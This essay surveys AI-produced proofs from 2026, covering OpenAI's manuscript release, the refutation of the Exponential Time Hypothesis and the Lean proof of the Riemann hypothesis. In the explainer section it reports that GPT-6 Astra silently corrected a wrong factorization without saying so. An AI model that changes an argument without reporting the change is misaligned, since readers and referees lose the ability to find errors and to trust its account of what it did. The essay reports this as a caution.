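The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is more vulnerable to error than most because it depends on other new results from the same release. The original problem, posed in 1900, asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, but they did not know whether one could do so for solutions in fractions. The obvious way to show that none could was to find a certain simple kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The 1970 result would then have carried over to fractions,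 but nobody could find such a formula. OpenAI's 62-page proof that there is no algorithm relies instead on two other results in the release. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed either.

The risk of error grows when manuscripts rely on one another. Suppose each manuscript without a machine check has a 95 percent chance of being right, an invented figure, and that mistakes occur independently. A manuscript that relies on two other unchecked ones then has a 0.95³, or about 86 percent, chance of being sound. With ten such manuscripts in a chain, the chance falls to about 60 percent. This is too pessimistic in one way, since a theorem can be true even when its proof fails, and authors can often find another proof. But the calculation suggests that formalizing one manuscript that many others use does more good than formalizing several that nobody builds on. For example,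 four others in the release cite the zeta paper, and because Lean has checked it, they inherit no risk from it.

By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Buzzard still mentioned only the three retractions in his post five weeks after the release. Together, the retractions and early repairs affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2 percent. That share is reassuringly low, but it includes only known errors, most of which were found within four days. We could infer more from it about the remaining papers if we knew how many of them an expert had read to the end.

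Volunteers made the first organised attempt to work through the papers. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the write-ups, which they described as sometimes hard to understand and incompletely cited. They also asked for reviewers and wanted each to say which of OpenAI's subject categories they could judge.

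### What mathematicians had asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) told AI companies how to publish results like these. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. In September, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter against the way AI companies were treating mathematics. OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians to form an external advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent group instead and invited others to join. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

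AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. The rest is advice for companies that continue, and AGMAI says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported it.

AGMAI's advice depends on whether anybody understands the proof. A mathematician who does should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody does, AGMAI wants the company to publish promptly and in a usable form, and then to help pay for the work of understanding the result. Here is how OpenAI's release compares with the main requests.

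| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No more tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued testing |
| Release of significant results as soon as possible | Published a week after the advice came out |
| A thorough literature search, with proofs in the style of ordinary papers | Published papers with some gaps in citation and some poor writing; promised to improve future ones |
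| A scholarly repository outside any AI company's control | Used its own GitHub repository; said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| For each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and summaries for 10 results, with estimates of computing; did not name the model |
| Formal proofs as far as possible, with a clear account of what is still missing | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half of the manuscripts, some of it for lesser results |
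| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI says that most results came from a single prompt, but a prompt can be one line that states the problem or a page that suggests how to solve it. Only ten prompts are public, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had with the rest. Tristan Buckmaster had raised a similar question about Navier-Stokes a month earlier.

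OpenAI had promised money but had not yet said who would decide how to spend it. AGMAI insisted that companies should not direct the work of understanding the proofs, even when their own models produced them. A company that picked the workshop topics could easily favour the results that made its models look best. AGMAI did not want to make those decisions either.

OpenAI openly disagreed with the first request. In its post, the company says that it wants to give scientists the most capable tools and is working towards a responsible release of the model, and that it must therefore "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences." This argument has some merit, because a model may have been trained on the proofs of known theorems, so only open problems can show whether it can do research. But the argument supports testing the model more than it supports releasing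 all these manuscripts. A company could test a model on a few dozen hard problems without outsiders having to read 722 manuscripts.

AGMAI also discussed access to the models. In October, mathematicians could read the proofs but could not use the model that had written them. Capucci (2026), who liked AGMAI's recommendations, concluded from them that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician fair access than by solving problems themselves. The people working on a problem would then be the ones using AI on it, and they would be better able to understand the answer.

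The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) was much more critical. The association, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, wrote that no mathematician had asked for the results and that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association is right that OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request. But by 29 September the model had already solved many of the problems, and AGMAI's advice in that case was to release the results as soon as possible. Keeping them secret would have left people working for years on questions OpenAI had already answered.

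AGMAI's advice pulled OpenAI in two directions. The group wanted a prompt release, but it also wanted literature searches, hundreds of rewritten papers and finished formal proofs, all of which take time. OpenAI chose to release quickly, and a few more weeks of computing might have fixed some of the defects that followed, such as the unfinished Lean code. The volunteers who began rewriting the papers on 24 October were doing work that AGMAI had specifically said companies should not leave to mathematicians.

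### More proofs than readers

Greiffenhagen estimates that refereeing an average paper takes eight to ten hours. At that rate, one person would need 6,000 to 7,000 hours, or three to four working years, to read all 722 manuscripts once. Eight to ten hours is surely too little for papers of 62 or 199 pages on famous problems. Some referees spend 50 hours on a paper, which would bring the total to about 36,000 hours, or 20 work-years. The model's successful attempts took about 1,100 hours of computing, and it could run many of them at once.

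The 20 work-years cannot be spread evenly across the many thousands of researchers in mathematics, because each paper needs a specialist in its area. A paper on Lech's conjecture needs a commutative algebraist, probably one who has worked on multiplicities. Several papers in one narrow area go to the same few people, who also have their own research and teaching. Journals already struggle to find referees for papers by human authors.

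The usual shortcuts do not work either. An unreleased model has no track record, and its mistakes may not be where a person would make them. A referee who gets stuck cannot question the author the way Nick Katz questioned Andrew Wiles. AGMAI notes that the person who prompted an AI may be unable to understand its argument, let alone take responsibility for it. Readers also had no access to the model itself. They can ask another AI, which may well give a good explanation, but they then have to judge whether that explanation is right.

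Lean can do much of the checking. If OpenAI finished formalizing the manuscripts, experts could establish which theorems were true by reading only the statements and definitions, which would take a small fraction of 36,000 hours. But they would still not know how the proofs worked. A few days before the release, Buzzard observed in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that the deepest AI proofs had typically come with a badly written paper or none at all. Some had a complete formal proof, which left no doubt that the theorem was true but gave little idea of what was new in the argument.

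He borrowed an example from Peter Scholze. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions are needed to generate the others. Curves of high rank are very hard to find. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank 29, they could explain geometrically where it came from. The more recent curves of rank 30 and 31 were presented only as equations. Scholze commented that "we didn't learn anything really."

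With so few readers, the famous results get most of the attention. The zeta paper had an independent machine check and a follow-up paper within days of the release, but years may pass before anyone carefully reads a counterexample to a little-known conjecture. That delay would have done little harm when hardly anyone used such papers, but a model can now find the result in the literature and build on it long before a specialist has looked at the proof.

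## Machine proofs that people soon understood

According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on Monday 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years. By Wednesday, two researchers outside the companies had posted simpler disproofs.

### What the hypothesis ruled out

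A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that are each true or false. A clause lists three variables with a value for each, and it holds if at least one variable has its listed value. For example, "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" is a clause. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. Engineers can translate many problems in chip design and scheduling into this form. The same is possible for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

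With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, lists about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), as the record in August 2026. At that rate, ten extra variables multiply the work by more than 14. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for some fixed δ > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. If it is true, people might lower 1.307 to 1.1 or 1.001, but they could never get arbitrarily close to 1.

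A 2^o(n) algorithm is one whose exponent, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. It eventually beats 2^(δn) for every δ, so a single example refutes ETH. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the time OpenAI's algorithm takes on a formula with n variables and m clauses as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

where each O hides a constant. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works for clauses of any fixed length.

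The improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables, n. A hypothetical algorithm that needs exactly 2^(n/√(log₂ n)) steps illustrates this. For n = 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 variables, its exponent is n/4, compared with 0.386n for the old record. For n = 2^100 the exponent is n/10, and for n = 2^10,000 it is n/100. The fraction tends to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But if a hidden constant made the exponent ten times larger, the algorithm would be faster than the old record only above about 2^670 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

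### Counting solutions with tables

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, sets out how Anthropic's version works. It first turns the counting of solutions into one large sum. A tiny formula shows how this can be done, with clauses cut to two variables to keep it short:

x or y;  (not y) or z;  (not z) or (not x).

For each clause, we make a table with a 1 for each pair of values that satisfies it and a 0 for every other pair. We call the tables A(x, y), B(y, z) and C(z, x). For any choice of x, y and z, the product of the three entries is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products over all eight choices is the number of solutions, which is 2. If we write the tables as 2 × 2 matrices, this sum is the trace of ABC, the total of its diagonal entries, so we can compute it by multiplying matrices instead of checking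 the choices one by one.

For a large formula, each table covers a group of clauses, and every pair of tables shares a string of bits. Combining many tables takes a lot of computation in any order, because a combined table needs an entry for every setting of the bits it still shares with the remaining tables. If the tables share S bits in total, trying every setting takes 2^S steps. A good order for combining the tables reduces this to about 2^(4S/9) at best, which is still exponential in S.

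Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the sum before computing it. When two tables share a bit, we can think of each as holding its own copy, u and v, with a test that the copies are equal. The simplest way to rewrite such a test is

[u = v] = ½(1 + (−1)^u · (−1)^v),

where the left side is 1 if u and v are equal and 0 if they are not. In each term on the right, u and v appear in separate factors, so the two tables no longer depend on each other. Doing this for every bit would gain nothing, since it would produce 2^S terms. Anthropic's algorithm instead rewrites the tests for many bits together, as a sum of positive and negative terms that each have a cheap order of their own.

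Within each term, the algorithm merges groups of tables to get a smaller problem of the same kind, then repeats the procedure on that problem. If we count levels up from the smallest problem, each one squares the number of tables K, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^j and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(j/2), so the exponent falls like 1/√(log K). This gives the √(log n) in the running time. The factor log log n comes from a preparatory step called sparsification, which replaces a formula that has many clauses with a collection of formulas that have few.

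Beating the best known methods on general 3-SAT requires an exponent of roughly 1/10,000 per shared bit. If the exponent were exactly 1/√(log₂ K), reaching that value would take 2^100,000,000 tables. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proved bound starts to beat them at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and improved the analysis to lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT programs use. Majdoddin's analysis supports this prediction at least for algorithms built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's, because none of them can gain on general 3-SAT below about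 2^6,000 variables, however well somebody tunes the constants.

### From an unreadable draft to 18 pages

Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates the discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October. According to Xinzhiyuan's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper lists Claude as its only author and says Claude found the algorithm without human intervention. OpenAI's first manuscript is dated 17 October in the reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026). The two algorithms are built differently but reach the same bound.

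OpenAI handled this result more carefully than its October release. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that the company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. They signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the announcement. They also planned a working group to write a fully readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027.

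Both companies also supplied Lean proofs. An algorithm is harder to formalize than most theorems because one has to prove both its running time and its correctness. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a procedure that only compares strings of bits and combines the results. It runs in a reasonable time, which was "so painfully obviously true" that he left this out of an earlier write-up, but proving it in Lean for a formal model of a computer is very complicated.

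OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider read the formal statement and found it a correct version of the intended result, with a bound that is still 2^o(n) and therefore enough to refute ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied on AI models, without any mechanical check, to compare its Lean code with the printed argument. This problem is smaller than the headline suggests, because the kernel still checks the Lean proof itself and only the match between the code and the printed paper depends on the models' judgement. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper had the same weakness.

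The match soon mattered less for ETH because people wrote their own proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs by 28 October, and both gave up the best bound to get a simpler argument. Fortnow, who had not verified OpenAI's proof, told readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as "elementary and self-contained". *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement on AI. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions and formalize proof sketches, but they say the main ideas behind the constructions are their own.

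### Theorems that begin with "if"

Nobody can prove that 3-SAT is hard, so computer scientists prove conditional results, such as "if ETH is true, this problem has no fast algorithm." Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He admitted that some of the assumptions might be false but thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon, "so they do point to the extreme hardness of solving problems". One of his examples was the strong form of ETH, which says that as clauses get longer, no algorithm stays much faster than trying every choice. The strong form implies ETH, so it is now known to be false as well.

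The implications remain valid. One of them concerns the Independent Set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. A known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose number of points is at most a constant times the size of the formula. Combined with sparsification, this means that a 2^o(n) algorithm for Independent Set would give one for 3-SAT. So if ETH is true, Independent Set has no such algorithm. But ETH is false, so this argument doesn't rule one out. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that such algorithms do exist, because a reduction in the other direction turns the new 3-SAT algorithms into 2^o(n) algorithms for Independent Set.

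The conclusion may still be true for other problems. The same paper covers several in which the chosen points must form a connected network. A natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in the new running time gives an exponent of roughly n · √(log n) · log log n, which is more than n, so the method is slower than trying every set of points. The method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem either, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers have one less reason to expect such problems to be hard, but the new method doesn't give them a faster algorithm.

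*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to save much of the literature by assuming slightly less. The weaker assumption is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the exponent n by a little less than √(log n), and the hypothesis only rules out dividing it by a power of n.

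One of their examples is finding a closed route that visits every point of a network drawn without crossings. A reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a network with n points, where n is about s². An algorithm that found the route in 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^(1−2ε)) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Under ETH the result had been slightly stronger, excluding every 2^o(√n) algorithm. A *WIRED* headline had called decades of research "irrelevant", which is plainly an exaggeration for results like this one.

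Some results are harder to rescue. In the k × k Clique problem, one must pick one point from each of k rows of k points so that every two chosen points are joined. There are k^k choices, or 2^(k log k), and ETH implied that no algorithm could make that exponent substantially smaller. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to preserve the log k factor. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that the new algorithms are not known to help with the general problem either, and that Szeider proposes assuming directly that no algorithm can do better.

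The evidence for the replacements, as it was for ETH, is that nobody has found an algorithm that breaks them. The Satisfiability Hypothesis has a little more support, because Majdoddin proves that one family of algorithms modelled on Anthropic's can never reach 2^(n^(1−c)) for a fixed c > 0. But this result restricts only one approach, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if their hypothesis fails too.

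### Unique Games and AI as an explainer

Another of Fortnow's examples in 2016 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one label, following the links, and trying another label if there is a clash. The conjecture is that for every small ε > 0 and a large enough k, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies a share 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than a share ε.

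One AI model can explain a proof that another found. The proof in OpenAI's October release was hard to read. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a blogger who said that most of the papers were difficult even for experts. Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and the blogger wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but does a "better job writing them up".

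Fortnow also describes how a reader can check a proof carefully without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. Better writing would have saved him time, but it might not have given him that intuition. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by sampling a few places. Irit Dinur found a simpler proof more than a decade after the first.

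Some mathematicians now ask AI for the intuition first. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks it for the new ideas in a proof, then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He worked this way on another October result, OpenAI's proof that no L-function has a Landau-Siegel zero. L-functions are used to study prime numbers, and a zero of this kind would be particularly disruptive. Ben Green of Oxford obtained a reformulation through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said he claimed no human originality for it. Tao called it "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, worked with AI on Green's version and shortened the proof to three pages.

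An explanation can be clear and still describe a different argument from the one in the paper. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" with a wrong factorization, it used the right one without mentioning the change. A model asked to make a paper more readable could repair a faulty step in the same way, and the reader would not learn of the error.

How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. Kerr has a proof he worked through himself, which establishes the theorem even if it differs from OpenAI's. Mazor and Pass did not set out to explain either company's argument. But a referee has to judge the submitted text. The referee can use a rewritten version as a guide, but still has to find each of its steps in the original.

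Readers can also test an explanation by calculating something from it. Majdoddin wrote the account of Anthropic's algorithm with Claude's help, so it might describe the algorithm wrongly. The account implies that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm in Anthropic's paper starts to have an advantage at 2^33,858 clauses. Somebody else had separately calculated the same number from the Lean code. The account also reproduces a figure of 2^275,616 that Szeider had worked out for a different case. If the account had the recursion wrong, these exponents would be very unlikely to match to the last digit.

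Lean could check the proof inside a rewritten paper, but not a remark such as "the main idea is to merge the tables", because the remark makes no formal claim that could be false. A reader can test whether the remark is useful by trying the idea on a related problem, much as Fortnow finally understood Håstad's result by proving it again.

### Quantum computers and random inputs

In November 2026 AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009. It concerns how many bits of its input an algorithm has to look up. For some problems a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one, but the known examples depend on a special pattern in the input, such as a sequence that repeats. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers have no such advantage on most inputs.

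Aaronson and Ambainis had turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial p in the input bits, of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if p varies substantially over random inputs, some single bit has a substantial influence on it. The guaranteed influence may shrink as the degree grows, but not as the number of bits grows. The average of n random bits is consistent with this, because although no single bit affects it much, its variance is only 1/(4n), so it hardly varies when n is large. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary algorithm can look up the most influential bit, substitute its value into p and repeat. After a moderate number of look-ups, p is almost constant on most inputs, so the algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes".

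The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through and understood it.

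### Why some proofs took only days

On 20 November Tao listed three new results in order of how well people had digested them. The unforced Euler singularity came first because people could read its proof. The unforced Navier-Stokes singularity came second because its paper still needed a professional write-up. The generalized Riemann hypothesis came last because its proof, which Levent Alpöge had produced with an internal AI model, was enormous and existed only in Lean. All three results had Lean proofs, so the order does not reflect how certain the theorems are.

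Short arguments are easier to understand. People could work through 18 pages on ETH, or three on Landau-Siegel zeros, in a few days. But a long first draft doesn't always mean that the argument has to be long. Impagliazzo could not follow OpenAI's original ETH manuscript, yet a much shorter proof existed. Familiar tools also make a proof easier to understand. Sparsification had been standard in the study of 3-SAT for 25 years, and the unforced Navier-Stokes proof took a route experts had expected. The Riemann proof, by contrast, seemed on a very early analysis to draw on the full modern theory of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, which takes years to learn.

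People also understand a proof sooner when experts have a reason to read it. Hundreds of papers depended on ETH, so many people needed to know immediately whether and how it had failed. Experts have no such reason to read the proof of an obscure conjecture from the October release, even if it is short and elementary. There are too few cases to separate these causes, and they tend to occur together, since many people know the tools of a field that has many experts.

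People took somewhat longer to understand these proofs than the public dates suggest, because they had started before anything was released. The readable Euler paper came first on Tao's list partly because its three authors had already written it up for human readers. Nine days passed between the date on OpenAI's first ETH manuscript and the announcement, and Williams's team produced its clearer version before the proof came out. Nobody had done that work for the Riemann proof when it appeared, although Tao noted that its readers could at least ask a human author.

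## The Riemann hypothesis, proved in code that nobody has read

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean on his website. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it, but it came without a written proof. By the next afternoon, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct. But two days after the release, Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge, who admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

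### Primes and zeros

The zeta function starts out as an infinite sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which has a finite value when s is greater than 1. Leonhard Euler found that it equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The factor for a prime p expands into 1 + 1/pˢ + 1/p²ˢ + …. Multiplying all the factors out gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for every positive whole number n, because every such number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

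Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Every other zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the number of primes below x, and the wave of a zero with real part σ grows roughly like x^σ. Zeros off the centre line come in mirror-image pairs, so every zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right with a bigger wave. If all the zeros are on the line, the number of primes never differs from its predicted value by much more than √x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the usual prediction is about 38,000 too high, while √x is a million. OpenAI's October result gave a bound of roughly x^(7/8), which is about 32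 billion here, nearly as large as the number of primes.

The generalized hypothesis is about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, which give each term of the sum a weight that depends on a remainder. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) uses division by 4 as its example. Numbers with remainder 1 get the weight +1, those with remainder 3 get −1, and even numbers get 0:

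L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

If the zeros of every such function in the strip also have real part ½, then the primes with remainder 1 and the primes with remainder 3 each keep to their predicted number with an error of about √x. The zeta function is the case in which every weight is 1, so the generalized hypothesis contains the original. (Some mathematicians use the name for much wider families of functions, which Alpöge's proof does not cover.)

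### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge had wanted to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He expected to get to it decades later and meanwhile tried to learn every tool it might need. An earlier attempt by Claude alone had failed, but Anthropic says the model proved something new about the zeros in the process. Alpöge was one of two mathematicians at the company who worked through that result.

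The successful argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in modular arithmetic by limiting how many solutions they have. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, even when repeated zeros are counted each time. If somebody can build one for which every solution of the equation is a tenfold zero, as 0 is for x¹⁰, then the equation has at most 100 solutions. The number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity, which mathematicians check by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious version for ordinary primes.

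On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, including the proof that no L-function has a Landau-Siegel zero. Alpöge recognised that proof as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. A timeline Claude compiled for his note starts that day. By his account, he found a simpler setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. They still needed a substitute for multiplicity.

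They used theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into one belonging to another. Applying many lifts in a chain imitates multiplicity, with each lift adding a little more of it. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to X should have a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge picked out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

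All of this comes from Alpöge, who warns that for the parts where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing summaries that might make no sense. But he is specific about what he contributed. In his account, an expert chose the problem, supplied the analogy and kept redirecting the model for weeks, whereas most results in the October release came from one prompt.

The proof was finished late on Sunday 15 November. Alpöge asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce it. Alpöge announced it the following Friday, one day after the company's shares began trading. He wrote that there had been a constraint to respect and that the cynical explanation of the timing was false.

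Alpöge gave the length of the written version, more than 250,000 pages, as his reason for publishing only code. At 10 pages a day, it would take more than 68 years to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he admitted the following Monday that the number was a "joke". He had let the text grow because he found big numbers funny, and the paper was actually about 60,000 pages long, which would still take more than 16 years to read at the same pace. Much of it was probably padding, since its first theorem began by pointing out that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

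### What the theorem states

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published on Xena four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the formal proof is valid rather than exploiting a fault in the kernel. Volunteers answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers yes to each.

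Buzzard's question about the statement was the easiest, because Mathlib already contained one. In 2024 he had pointed to it as a challenge that everybody knew was ridiculous. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that built this part of the library. Slightly rearranged, the statement is:

```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, z ≠ 1 → (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) →
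    riemannZeta z = 0 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The theorem covers every complex number `z` except 1 and the trivial zeros. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. The condition `z ≠ 1` excludes that value from the theorem. The next condition excludes the trivial zeros, since −2(k + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the zeta function is zero at any other `z`, the real part of `z` is ½.

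A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll's project had used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definition were wrong.

There is also a way around the zeta function altogether. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to get Robin's inequality, which mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n. The inequality is

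σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n  for every n > 5040,

where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,877. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's zeta function can read this statement instead, since it needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

### Compiling and comparing

To check the proof, Lean had to compile 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks Sutherland ran at MIT, where his build finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people also reported builds without errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a full build on servers at the University of Waterloo and includes the scripts Rubinstein used.

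A successful build doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and such a program could in principle tamper with the tools that check the proof. Volunteers dealt with this by exporting the proof to a file that lists every definition, statement and proof in the raw form that a kernel reads. The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. It contains nothing to execute, so a checker can read it on a computer that has never run Alpöge's code.

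People who built the code separately got byte-for-byte identical exports. One of them built it in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. Sutherland also published a fingerprint of the file, a short string computed from its contents that would change if any character did, so others can confirm they are checking the same proof.

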